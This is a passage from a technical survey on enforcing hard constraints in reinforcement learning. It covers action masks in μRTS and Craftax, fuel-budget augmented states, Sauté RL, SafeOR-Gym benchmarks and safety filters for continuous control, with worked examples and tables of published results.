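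The agent usually has two units to command, its base and one worker. A randomly chosen cell therefore contains one of them 12.5 per cent of the time on a 4×4 map, but only about 0.35 per cent on a 24×24 map.

One group of agents had a mask on the choice of unit and attack target. This mask was incomplete. For example, the agents could still order a worker to harvest in the wrong direction. Other agents had no mask and lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action. All agents trained with PPO for 500,000 steps, with four random seeds per setting. The table gives their average returns at the end of training.

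| Map | Mask | No penalty | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 30.25 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The masked agents reached 40 on every map, while the others stayed at 1 or below on all but the smallest. Masked agents found their first reward within about 400 steps, regardless of map size. On the three larger maps, the unmasked agents took between 2,000 and 17,000 steps to find one, and then failed to improve.

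On the larger maps, penalised agents had almost stopped commanding invalid units by the end in eight of the nine combinations of map and non-zero penalty. They still harvested very little, presumably because they had settled on valid orders that achieved nothing. With no penalty, agents on the 24×24 map were still choosing empty cells in about 198 of every 200 steps.

In theory, a mask is the extreme case of a penalty. *VAM* (2026), a study of chess-playing language models, points out that as the penalty for a forbidden move grows without bound, the best policy gives such moves zero probability. But the agent still has to find that policy. In μRTS, the largest penalty had the worst results, because an agent that loses a point for almost everything it tries soon stops trying. With a penalty of 0.01, the agent solved the smallest map, but no penalty worked on the others.

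All the agents had the same maps, reward and learning algorithm, so their returns differed because of how they handled the rule. Harvesting was easy to discover once the agent's orders went to real units. The apparent exploration difficulty was a side effect of enforcing the rule by trial and error, and the mask removed both.

### Removing the mask after training

Huang and Ontañón also trained agents with the mask and then tested them without it. The agents' returns fell from 40 to 33.5 on the 4×4 map, 25.9 on the 10×10 map and about 17 on the two largest. On those two maps, the agents wasted between 150 and 166 steps per episode on invalid units. This happened because the gradient for invalid choices was zero, so training had never taught the network to score them low.

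The agents that lost their masks still did far better than the penalised agents on the three larger maps. However, an invalid order in μRTS only wastes a turn, so occasional valid orders still count. A robot that lost its mask could do serious damage with its first forbidden action.

Naive masking did less harm to returns than one might expect from the mathematics. Agents trained this way reached returns of 40 on the two middle maps and 38.5 on the largest. On the smallest they averaged 59.6, because they learned to cross the map and harvest extra resources. But their policies changed much more between updates, measured by KL divergence, and learning slowed as the maps grew. On the 24×24 map they needed 49 per cent of the training steps to reach a return of 40, compared with 18 per cent for correct masking.

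A follow-up, *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021), moved from harvesting to complete matches, training agents on a 16×16 map against programs from past μRTS competitions. Masking every part of an action improved results considerably, but masking only the type of action, such as "move" or "attack", made little difference. The earlier harvesting mask was also incomplete, but it covered the two parts with by far the most options. Masking the parts where most choices are invalid probably matters more than masking every part.

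The best agent won 91 per cent of its games after 63 hours of training on a single machine. This result can't be attributed to the mask alone, because the agent also had a more elaborate network, a mix of opponents and extra rewards for useful steps such as producing units. A drawback of the extra rewards was that runs with nearly equal total reward could win at very different rates.

### Why training without a mask fails

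The proof about gradients shows that masking is legitimate, but not why unmasked agents do so badly. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes their failure to parameters shared between states.

In a dungeon game, an agent might have to walk along a corridor to a staircase and then use the action "descend". In the corridor, descending is invalid and wastes a turn, so each attempt trains the network to make it less likely. The network uses the same parameters to compute its scores at the staircase, so descending becomes less likely there too. By the time the agent reaches the stairs, it has almost stopped trying the action it needs.

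To make this precise, suppose the network describes each state s by a list of features φ(s) and scores an action as φ(s)ᵀw(a), where w(a) is a list of weights for that action. While the agent has visited only states where action a is invalid, each update lowers the action's score at the unvisited staircase s* by

κ = η φ(s*)ᵀ E[ π(a | s) |A(s, a)| φ(s) ].

Here η is the step size, A(s, a) is the advantage and the average is over the visited states. The invalid action must always be worse than some valid one, which makes its advantage negative. The staircase's features must also overlap with the corridor's, so that κ is positive.

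Let K be the sum of κ over all updates so far. The score of "descend" at the staircase has then fallen by K. The changes to all the scores in a state add up to zero, so the other scores have risen by K in total. If the n actions started with equal scores, it follows that the sum in the softmax's denominator is at least as large as it was at the start. The probability of descending at the staircase is therefore at most

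e^(−K) / n.

For example, if each update lowers the score there by 0.08, K equals 4 after 50 updates, and the probability is at most 1.8 per cent of its starting value.

Zabounidis and colleagues describe this decay as exponential in the number of updates, which would require κ to stay roughly constant. But κ includes π(a | s), the probability of trying the action in the corridor, so each update subtracts less as attempts become rarer. In the simplest case, with a constant advantage, the probability would fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of updates, which is slower but can still make an action very rare before the agent first needs it.

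An entropy bonus, the usual remedy for policies that stop exploring, gives little protection against this suppression. In the published version of the paper, Zabounidis and colleagues explain that the bonus provides no direct update in states the agent hasn't visited. It starts to counter the suppression only once the agent reaches the staircase, when the probability there is already small.

### Staircases in Craftax and doors in MiniHack

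The main experiments used Craftax, a survival game with nine floors and 43 actions. Typically, only five to eight actions are valid at once. The agent can descend only if it is standing on a ladder and has killed eight monsters on the current floor. Invalid actions do nothing and carry no penalty, so any suppression had to come from wasted turns alone.

The first measure was the probability of descending in states where descending was valid. Without a mask, this probability fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. With a mask, it was between about 0.5 and 1.

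The action's probability did recover in a related run that had no mask but added a validity predictor. It jumped back above 0.1 after 125 to 150 million steps, as the network learned to represent ladder states differently from the rest. After a billion steps of training, the final returns were close, at 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. In Craftax, suppression therefore mainly delayed learning rather than preventing it.

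MiniHack, a set of small tasks built on the dungeon game NetHack, gave similar results. In the five-room task, the agent must open doors on its way to a staircase. Without a mask, the probability of opening a door within reach fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. With the largest network, unmasked agents took 84 per cent of the training steps to reach a return of 1, the reward for finding the staircase, compared with 63 per cent for masked agents. With a smaller recurrent network, unmasked agents took 29 per cent and masked agents 16 per cent. The unmasked agents caught up with the masked agents on both networks.

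Some of the agents that failed in μRTS might also have recovered with much longer training, since they trained for only 500,000 steps, 2,000 times fewer than in Craftax. Zabounidis and colleagues did not test μRTS, but the same mechanism could operate there. Commanding a cell is invalid until a worker steps onto it, and by then the network may have learned to avoid choosing that cell.

### Learning to predict which moves are valid

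A simulator can usually report which moves are valid, but a physical robot may not have this information. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore add an output for each action that predicts whether it is valid in the current state. During training, the true mask of valid actions restricts what the agent can do and provides the labels for the predictor. After training, the agent blocks every action whose predicted chance of being valid is below one half.

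The predictor shares most of its network with the policy, so training it to recognise valid moves also changes how the policy represents states. With a mask alone, the network's representations of states where an action was valid had a correlation of about 0.8 or more with those of states where it was invalid. The predictor reduced this correlation to about 0.4.

The training loss weights each error in the learned mask by how much it would change the policy, so wrongly blocking a move the policy strongly favours counts more than an error about a move it would never choose. With the largest network, the agent scored 43.2 in Craftax using this mask, compared with 21.2 using a mask trained with a standard, unweighted loss.

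| Network | Trained without a mask | Trained with a mask, true mask in use | Mask and predictor, true mask in use | Mask and predictor, learned mask in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 26.9 | 30.4 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Largest | 43.9 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

Zabounidis and colleagues report that the learned mask reduced final return by 2 per cent, to 43.2 from the 43.9 of an agent trained without any mask. The same agent scored 48.8 with the true mask, which puts the learned mask 11 per cent lower. The learned mask only roughly matched unmasked training, but it does give engineers an explicit list of predictions that they can inspect and correct.

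Agents trained with a mask but no predictor scored −0.9 in Craftax when they lost the true mask. Each lost point of health lowers the score by 0.1, so an agent would get −0.9 by losing nine points and achieving nothing. The drop was much worse than in μRTS. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute it partly to the missing predictor, so it may reflect the test setup as well as the policy.

The predictor was about 99 per cent accurate. If that rate applies evenly to all 43 actions, it makes a mistake roughly every two or three steps. That is good enough for a game in which invalid moves do nothing, but a learned mask of this quality can't enforce a hard limit.

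### When the agent must discover the rules

The predictor needs correct answers during training. In the text adventure Zork, players learn that a command is invalid only after typing it, when the game replies, for example, that there is no tree to climb. In *Learn What Not to Learn*, Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018) trained one network to play and another to predict these rejections. The second network removes a command only when it predicts rejection with high confidence, so the agent seldom loses a useful one. Under the assumptions of their theory, the number of times the agent tries each invalid command has an upper bound that grows slowly during training.

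In a small quest with 215 commands, this agent did about as well as one that started with only the 35 relevant ones. In the full game, with 1,227 commands, the agent scored only 16 of a possible 350 points, and doubling the training didn't help. With only the 131 commands needed to finish the game, which the researchers took from a tutorial, it scored 39, and 44 after twice the training. Removing useless commands helped, but the agent still had to discover a long sequence of correct ones.

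Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, ask how many mistakes an agent must make to learn an unknown mask. They note that if the agent knows the mask, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. In their model the agent doesn't know it, and an invalid action ends the episode. Each pair of state and action has d known features, and a weighted sum of these determines whether the action is valid. The agent doesn't know the weights, but it learns the exact value of the sum after each attempt.

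After d attempts with sufficiently different features, the agent can work out all the weights. If it avoids every mistake it could have predicted, it makes at most d mistakes. Each episode is worth at most H, so the total loss is at most dH, and in the worst case no algorithm can do much better.

Penalties are a poor way to teach an agent the rules. Whether a move is valid is fixed, so the agent can learn it from one attempt, but a penalty mixes that information into a noisy reward that the agent has to average over many attempts.

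Where the agent makes its mistakes also matters. Suppose it must find the right door among many, and already knows a safe route that earns nearly the full return and ends at a similar set of doors. Testing doors at the start risks the whole episode, while testing them at the end of the route risks only the last reward. An optimistic algorithm never takes the route, because it estimates a slightly higher return for every untested door. Reboul and colleagues propose a planner that weighs the reward an agent gives up against its chance of learning something new. In simulations with random rules, the planner lost less reward than the optimistic algorithm, especially when the agent already knew a similar set of rules.

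The bound depends on receiving an exact number after every attempt, but Zork only accepts or rejects a command. Even in the ideal case, the agent breaks the rule up to d times while learning it, which is tolerable in a game but not where the rule must never be broken.

### What a mask requires

An ordinary mask needs a finite list of actions, because it works by setting individual probabilities to zero. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) adapts masking to continuous controls, such as the force on a joint. A mask also needs a test of whether an action is allowed that a program can run before the agent acts. This test may take microseconds in a board game but extensive simulation in building design, one of Reboul and colleagues' examples, where each action refines a plan that must be checked against the project's requirements. The test must also have all the information it needs, such as how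 much fuel is left when the mask enforces a fuel budget.

When these conditions hold, the agent obeys the rule at every step during and after training, and there is no multiplier to tune. The mask doesn't make it easier to choose among the valid moves. In Craftax, even the masked agent's return of 45.6 was only about a fifth of the maximum of 226, and StarCraft II remains hard to explore even when every move is legal.

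## A fuel budget that may never be exceeded

Suppose a delivery van has 5 units of fuel and no filling station on its route. No single road needs more than 5 units, but whether the van can take the next one depends on the roads it has already driven. The van's location alone isn't enough to determine which roads a mask should forbid.

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study limits of this kind. An anytime constraint requires the total cost so far to stay within the budget B after every step, with probability one:

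P(c₁ + … + c_k ≤ B for every k from 1 to H) = 1,

where H is the number of steps. If costs are never negative, this is the same as a budget that holds in every episode. It becomes stricter when the van can refuel, which McMahan and Zhu treat as a negative cost. A van that burns 6 units from a 5-unit tank and then takes on 3 ends with a total of 3, which looks fine at the end of the trip. In reality it would have stopped before it reached the pump.

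### Making the budget part of the environment

The remedy is to use a budget-augmented state (s, u), where s is the ordinary state and u is the fuel used so far. The allowed actions are

A(s, u) = { a : P(u + c ≤ B) = 1 },

where c is the fuel that action a uses in state s, which may be random. An action is allowed only if its worst possible fuel use still fits, however unlikely that worst case is.

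After each action the state changes to (s′, u + c), and the rewards stay as they were. The new state depends only on the old one and the action, so this is an ordinary Markov decision process with a mask. Any standard planning or learning algorithm can be applied to it. If each action's fuel use is fixed, the best return from step h onwards is

V_h(s, u) = max [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′, u + c(s, a)) ],

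where the maximum covers only the actions in A(s, u) and the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

The agent doesn't need to randomise here, unlike in the two-state problem. Under an anytime constraint, every action a randomised policy might take must be acceptable on its own, so the agent can always take the best of them.

### Driving without a fuel gauge

The state has to include the fuel used. Suppose the van's first delivery takes 2 or 4 units with equal probability, depending on traffic, and a second delivery takes 3 units and earns x. A van with a fuel gauge makes the second delivery whenever the first took 2 units, and earns x/2 from it on average. A van without a gauge can never make the second delivery, because it would run out of fuel half the time. It therefore earns x/2 less on average, and x can be as large as we like. McMahan and Zhu prove that policies that ignore past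 costs can be arbitrarily poor even with one state, two actions and two steps.

An average limit of 5 would not help, because the van could meet it exactly and still run out of fuel on a third of its trips. A stricter average limit would prevent this only by ruling out the second delivery, however much it pays.

### Dead ends

The mask defined above checks one action at a time, so it can let the van get stuck. Suppose the van starts with 5 units and must get home. The mask allows the hill road to a village because it uses only 3 units. The only road from the village also uses 3, but the van has 2 left. The van has not exceeded its budget, but being at the village with 2 units left is a dead end because the mask allows no action there.

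*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) describes a way to remove such traps when the transitions are known and deterministic. The method first removes the forbidden actions from every state. If that leaves a state with no actions, it also removes every action that leads to that state. This may leave other states with no actions, so the method repeats the step until nothing changes.

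The next table adds two more routes. The valley road leads to a junction, where the only way on is through a quarry, and the road home from the quarry uses 3 units of fuel. The motorway goes straight home and uses 5 units. The numbers in brackets show fuel use.

| Position | Fuel left | Allowed by the simple mask | After one round of pruning | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 5 | Hill road (3), valley road (1), motorway (5) | Valley road, motorway | Motorway |
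| Village | 2 | None | None | None |
| Junction | 4 | Quarry road (2) | None | None |
| Quarry | 2 | None | None | None |

The first round removes the hill road and the quarry road, because each leads straight to a state with no actions. The junction then has no actions left, so the second round removes the valley road. A third round changes nothing. The actions that remain at the depot form the safe action set, which contains every action after which the van can still respect its limit.

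Scobee and Sastry note that the meaning of a state with no allowed actions is less clear when transitions are random. A hard limit resolves this because it permits no chance of reaching such a state, so pruning must remove every action that could lead to one. A planner that works backwards from the end of the trip gets the same result if it gives these states a value of minus infinity.

Another way to find the safe action set is to calculate the least fuel the van needs to finish after each choice. The totals are 6 for the hill road, 6 for the valley road and 5 for the motorway, so only the motorway fits. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) applies a similar test to agents that learn from recorded data, and allows an action only if its minimum expected future cost fits the remaining budget. When costs are random, this test supports a limit on the average cost, but a hard limit would need a test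 of the worst case.

Both calculations need a map. A van that learns by trial and error discovers that the village is a trap by getting stuck there. McMahan and Zhu leave open how to learn a policy for an anytime constraint without violating the constraint during training.

Pruning is unnecessary if every state has an action that is certain to use no fuel. If the van can always park, it can never be forced over its budget, and the simple mask already allows exactly the right states. But a van that parks in the village with 2 units left still has undelivered parcels, and an aircraft in flight can't stop using fuel.

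Mguni, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, treat these two kinds of limit separately. Their agent has a fixed budget for interventions such as insulin doses. The state includes the remaining budget, a mask blocks any intervention that would exceed it, and doing nothing never uses any of it. They prove that the agent never exceeds the budget. The mask can't prevent dangerously low blood sugar, which depends on later chance events and on earlier doses that are still acting. To reduce that risk, the agent simulates a few steps ahead and rejects doses that look unsafe. This check relies on predictions and sampled futures, so it doesn't guarantee safety in the way the mask guarantees the budget.

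### Where the simplicity ends

The reduction makes the limit easy to respect, but finding the best policy within it can still be very hard. Suppose the van can make any of three deliveries, each a separate trip from the depot.

| Delivery | Fuel | Payment | Payment per unit of fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Y | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Z | 2 | 6 | 3 |

With 5 units of fuel, the van starts with X if it chooses the delivery that pays the most per unit. It can then add Y for a total of 13, but it has no fuel left for Z. Making deliveries Y and Z instead earns 15.

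This is the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. McMahan and Zhu turn any knapsack problem into an anytime-constrained one with a single state. At each step the agent takes or leaves one item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so the constrained problem is too. The difficulty lies entirely in choosing the best combination of items. Exploration is not hard, and the agent cannot reach a dead end because leaving an item adds no weight.

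The problem can be much easier if the only aim is to keep going without running out of fuel. *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes* (Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues, 2020) considers vehicles that can refill to full capacity at certain places. It shows how to find a policy that never exhausts the fuel and visits a goal again and again with probability one. The method runs in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A follow-up, *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints* (Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues, 2021), produces policies that pursue the goal while there is enough fuel and turn towards a refilling point when there is not, but like the earlier method it is not designed to find the highest return.

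### How finely to measure fuel

The knapsack result concerns the worst case, and many fuel-budget problems are much easier. If the tank holds 100 units and every road uses a whole number of them, the fuel used can take only 101 values, from 0 to 100. A map with 20 locations then has at most 2,020 budget-augmented states, few enough to solve exactly. A second budget of the same size would raise the maximum to 20 × 101², or about 204,000, so this approach suits problems with few budgets.

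The number of states grows when costs need many digits. If each step offers a choice between using no fuel and using an arbitrary amount, such as 0.7316…, that varies from step to step, every combination of choices can give a different total. After 15 steps there may be 2¹⁵ = 32,768 totals. McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute on a problem of this size, even though the problem had only one underlying state.

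McMahan and Zhu build the augmented states forwards from the start of the trip, adding only the totals that allowed actions can produce. This helps when few totals are reachable, but in the worst case the number of states still grows exponentially. The method runs in polynomial time if the number of digits in the costs grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. McMahan and Zhu point out that their algorithms are technically efficient on any real computer, because computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits, although the algorithms can still be far too slow.

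### Rounding the fuel or rounding the reward

One shortcut is to measure fuel more coarsely. McMahan and Zhu round each step's fuel use down to a multiple of some amount ℓ and solve the rounded problem. Rounding omits less than ℓ of fuel per step, so it omits less than Hℓ over H steps. With 50 steps and ℓ = 0.02, the van might exceed its budget by up to 1 unit of fuel, but its policy's return is at least as high as that of the best policy for the true budget.

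A real tank has no spare unit, so the van can plan with a budget of B − 1, which keeps the hidden fuel within B. But a slightly smaller budget can earn much less. If the only paying delivery needs exactly 5 units, cutting the budget from 5 to 4.99 reduces the return from the full payment to nothing. This jump also rules out methods such as linear programming, which rely on the best return changing smoothly with the limit.

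On random knapsack problems, McMahan and Zhu found that the version that never overspends achieved values close to those of the version that may, even in the worst of ten trials. The rounded method handled 100 steps in about 2 seconds, but this tested only speed, since the budget of 100 was too large for the agent to exceed.

McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, rounds the reward instead of fuel use, which avoids the choice between exceeding the fuel budget and planning with a smaller one. The method computes the least fuel needed to earn at least a given reward. For the three deliveries, earning at least 15 takes 5 units of fuel and earning any more takes 6, so 15 is the most the van can earn with 5 units. Rounding the rewards loses a little return but keeps the fuel calculation exact, so the van never exceeds its budget.

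With one constraint and certain conditions on the rewards, this method can get arbitrarily close to the best return in polynomial time. It also works for deterministic policies under an average limit, the problem that Feinberg proved NP-hard in 2000. His result rules out an efficient algorithm that solves every case exactly (unless P = NP), but not an efficient approximation.

The method doesn't extend to two constraints. If a second constraint required the van to earn at least 15, for instance, just finding a feasible policy would mean solving the knapsack problem. McMahan and Zhu had already proved that finding a policy that satisfies two anytime constraints is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can always find one, even with a poor return.

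In *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan (2025) allows each limit to be exceeded by a small amount ε. For a fixed number of constraints, the algorithm finds, in polynomial time, a policy whose return is at least as high as the best possible under the true limits. It can handle different kinds of constraints together, such as a fuel limit for every trip and a limit on average collisions.

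Average limits need a different addition to the state, because a costly outcome in one branch can be offset by a cheap one in another. The agent carries an artificial budget b, and at each step chooses a new budget b(s′) for every possible next state so that

c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s′) ≤ b.

If the next state is equally likely to be a busy street or an empty one, an agent with 4 units to allocate could give 6 to the busy street and 2 to the empty one, for an average of 4. McMahan also proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can give a better general guarantee unless P = NP.

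### Sauté RL: a penalty instead of a mask

All these methods require knowing in advance how much of the budget each action might use, and a robot that learns from experience often lacks this information. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) keeps the budget in the state but drops the mask. The agent sees its remaining budget z, which starts at d and falls by the amount each step uses. The agent receives its ordinary reward as long as z is at least zero, but once z is negative it receives a fixed penalty of n at every step instead.

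Sauté RL penalises an agent only for exceeding the budget, whereas the fixed penalties discussed earlier apply to every unit of cost. A large penalty n therefore doesn't discourage an agent with plenty of budget left from using it. In theory n is infinite, and any policy with a finite expected return then stays within the budget with probability one. In practice n has to be finite, so an agent may still accept a small risk of an overrun if the reward is high enough.

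The change affects only the environment, so it can be combined with almost any learning algorithm. Sootla and colleagues first tried it on a pendulum that had to swing upright while mostly avoiding a range of unsafe angles. They trained three algorithms with five random seeds each and tested the policies on 100 episodes. With Sauté RL, all three stayed within the budget in every test episode. The Lagrangian versions and CPO each exceeded it in some episodes.

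On a double pendulum, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit only on average. They favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others, so their costs varied widely between episodes. Sauté RL had the best overall results. On a Safety Gym task with the Point robot, a few of its episodes still exceeded the budget. Most of its episodes had returns as high as TRPO-Lagrangian's, but its average return was lower because in a few the robot put safety far ahead of the task.

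Sootla and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn. On the double pendulum, removing the penalty gave results like those of unconstrained TRPO. Removing the remaining budget from the state made the agent overcautious, like the van without a gauge, so it left much of its budget unused and did the task worse. On the single pendulum, removing the remaining budget from the state made little difference, because every test started from nearly the same position and the time elapsed was a good guide to the budget left.

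Raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 on the double pendulum reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 produced more of them. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, because the task's ordinary costs were between 0 and 1. So increasing a finite penalty is not a dependable way to approach a hard limit.

Including the budget in the state lets the limit be changed after training. Agents trained with a budget of 60 did about as well with budgets of 40 and 80 as agents trained for those budgets, though they exceeded the limit in a few episodes. Training on random budgets between 5 and 100 kept costs within the limit more reliably.

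### Violations during training

Sootla and colleagues state that Sauté RL doesn't address violations during training. The agent learns the consequences of exceeding the budget by exceeding it. Their follow-up method, Simmer, starts with a strict budget and gradually raises it towards the real one. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, report that this greatly reduced the number of training episodes that exceeded the limit on the pendulum task. An initial burst of violations remained, which they call "inevitable" for a method that starts with no model of its environment.

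The follow-up also gives evidence that adding the remaining budget to the agent's state helps under an average limit. On the pendulum, PPO-Lagrangian had trouble converging with the default settings, but with this addition it rarely exceeded the limit. This may be because the agent gets information about the constraint at every step, whereas the ordinary version learns whether it met the limit only after the episode.

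The same choice between blocking an overrun and penalising it arises for language models that act over many turns. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) puts the remaining budget of steps, tokens or software calls into the text the agent reads. Most methods of this kind let the agent exceed its budget and may add a penalty, so it learns from overspending.

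### Planning and scheduling in SafeOR-Gym

Vans and pendulums are simple compared with the planning problems companies face. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine environments from operations research, the study of how to plan and schedule large operations. In one, the agent decides when to switch five power generators on and off over 24 hours. In another, it schedules batches in a chemical plant, where each batch occupies equipment and uses ingredients. Many of the tasks combine yes-or-no decisions with continuous quantities.

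The tests covered eight constrained algorithms, including CPO, FOCOPS and Lagrangian versions of TRPO and other methods, with a cost limit of 25. Costs measured rule violations such as overfilling a store, interrupting maintenance or producing a blend of the wrong quality. The table covers the main tests and shows how many algorithms had an average cost within the limit.

| Task | Algorithms within the limit | Lowest cost of any algorithm |
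|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain inventory | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Batteries on a power grid | 6 of 8 | 0.02 |
| Switching generators | 5 of 8 | 0 |
| Compressor maintenance | 1 of 8 | 19.9 |
| Compressor maintenance with random failures | 2 of 8 | 7.9 |
| Blending liquids | 0 of 8 | 180 |
| Batch scheduling, first version | 0 of 8 | 71 |
| Batch scheduling, second version | 0 of 8 | 71 |

An advantage of these tasks is that a conventional optimisation program can find the best possible plan that satisfies every constraint. On the generator task, FOCOPS violated no constraints and its operating cost was about 12 per cent above the optimum. Ramanujam and colleagues count a task as solved to "reasonable optimality" if some algorithm meets the limit and comes within 35 per cent of the optimal reward. By this standard, the first five tasks in the table were solved and the last three were not.

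In the inventory task, all eight algorithms had a cost of zero, but their returns ranged from 7,599 to −14,387. In the blending task, six algorithms earned almost nothing, and the two that earned something had costs above 33,000. The optimisation program had found a plan that met every constraint, so an impossible limit can't explain the failure.

TRPO-Lagrangian did best overall. It met the limit on five of the eight tasks, more than any other algorithm, while CPO met it on four. This agrees with the Safety Gym results, although the tasks are very different.

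Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the failures to abrupt changes in what is feasible. A slightly larger batch may need a machine that is already in use, or leave too little of an ingredient for the next task. Small changes in the policy can therefore cause large jumps in cost, which makes gradients unreliable. Delays add to the problem because a decision can break a rule many steps later.

All eight algorithms learned from costs assigned after they acted, although the environments already contained much of the information a mask would need. In the batch-scheduling task, the program calculates the largest batch that the current stock permits, reduces any larger request to that size and records the difference as a cost. Blocking oversized requests beforehand would remove that cost, but it would not prevent every violation. A permitted batch can finish several steps later and overfill a store,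 so the mask would also have to account for future stock levels. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest enforcing constraints directly when the agent chooses its action, and combining learned policies with conventional optimisation.

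## Safety filters for continuous control

Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall at 4 metres per second, and its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 2 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its maximum deceleration, which gives 16/4 = 4 metres. At twice the speed, it would need four times the distance. If the wall is 4 metres away, full braking is the only action that avoids a collision. If the wall is 3.9 metres away, the cart is already in a dead end, because even full braking can't prevent a collision.

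The rules of a game are enough to build a mask, but testing whether an action is safe for the cart requires a model of its dynamics (how its position and speed respond to each action). A safety filter is a program that runs this test on every action the agent proposes and changes the unsafe ones before they reach the motors. It works from the first step of training, whereas an agent trained with only a limit on average cost would have to hit the wall to learn to avoid it.

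### Which actions are safe

An action belongs to the safe action set if the cart can still avoid the wall for ever afterwards. Suppose the cart chooses an acceleration u between −2 and +2 and holds it for half a second. It then has a new speed and a new distance from the wall, and u is safe if the new distance is at least the new stopping distance. At 4 metres per second this gives:

| Distance to the wall | Safe accelerations |
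|---|---|
| 9 m | All, from −2 to +2 |
| 8 m | −2 to +1.63 |
| 6 m | −2 to 0 |
| 5 m | −2 to −0.94 |
| 4 m | Only −2 |
| 3.9 m | None |

For the cart, a formula describes every safe state. Most machines have no such formula, so engineers use one of several methods to compute a safe set. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys these methods. The test must never accept an unsafe action, but it may reject some safe ones, which makes the computation much easier.

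One method computes a control invariant set, a set of states that the machine can always stay inside by choosing suitable actions. The cart's invariant set contains every state in which the distance to the wall is at least the stopping distance, v²/(2a). Full braking keeps the cart in the set because it shortens the remaining distance and the stopping distance by the same amount. The filter allows an action if every state it might lead to lies in the set. If the brakes can deliver anything from 1.6 to 2 m/s², the method must use 1.6 to compute the set, and the stopping distance at 4 metres per second becomes 5 metres.

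Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can find safe sets even when they have complicated shapes. It works backwards from the forbidden states to all the states from which the machine can't avoid them. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at about four. Even a drone that flies only in a vertical plane has six: two for position, two for velocity, one for angle and one for rate of turn. Faster methods use simple convex shapes that fit inside the true safe set.

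A control barrier function takes a different approach. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and the filter limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh, for some constant α > 0.

The machine must approach the edge more slowly as it gets closer. For the cart, h can be the distance to the wall minus v²/(2a), and the condition becomes u ≤ a(αh/v − 1). With α = 1 and a speed of 4, the cart must stop accelerating 8 metres from the wall, brake at a rate of at least 1 at 6 metres, and brake fully at 4 metres. This is stricter than the table, but the braking increases gradually. For many machines the condition is linear in the action, so a computer can apply it quickly. Finding a suitable h is harder, especially when obstacles move.

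A predictive filter does most of its computation while the machine is running. At every step it searches for a plan that starts with an action close to the agent's proposal and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still. The machine carries out only the first action before the next search. If a search fails, the machine follows the rest of the previous plan, which still ends safely.

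### Replace, project or sample inside the set

Once the filter has the safe action set, there are several ways to keep the agent's actions within it. Suppose the cart is 5 metres from the wall and the agent proposes an acceleration of +1, but the highest safe value is −0.94.

Action replacement substitutes a safe action for the proposal, either a random one or a standard fallback such as full braking. Action projection picks the safe action nearest to the proposal, here −0.94. The agent can also sample only inside the safe set, which is the continuous version of a mask. One way to do this is to shrink the whole range of actions towards the centre of the safe set until the range fits inside it. A proposal of +1 then becomes −1.09 and a proposal of +2 becomes −0.94.

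Krasowski and colleagues compared these options on an inverted pendulum and a drone in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms and ten random seeds each. All the filtered agents stayed safe throughout, while the unfiltered agents still violated the safety constraints after their learning had levelled off. On the drone task, random replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened least often. With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the filter with no solution, and an action at the edge of the safe set often left very few safe actions at the next step.

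Their version of sampling inside the set was at a disadvantage because it could handle only box-shaped sets with the same centre as the full range of actions. *Excluding the Irrelevant* removed that restriction and tested sampling methods for general convex sets, with ten seeds per task. The table compares average returns.

| Task | Allowed share of actions | PPO without a filter | Random replacement | Best sampling method |
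|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal behind an obstacle | 70% | −71 | −60 | 19 |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 |
| Walking robot with a power limit | 8% | 1 | 235 | 1,942 |

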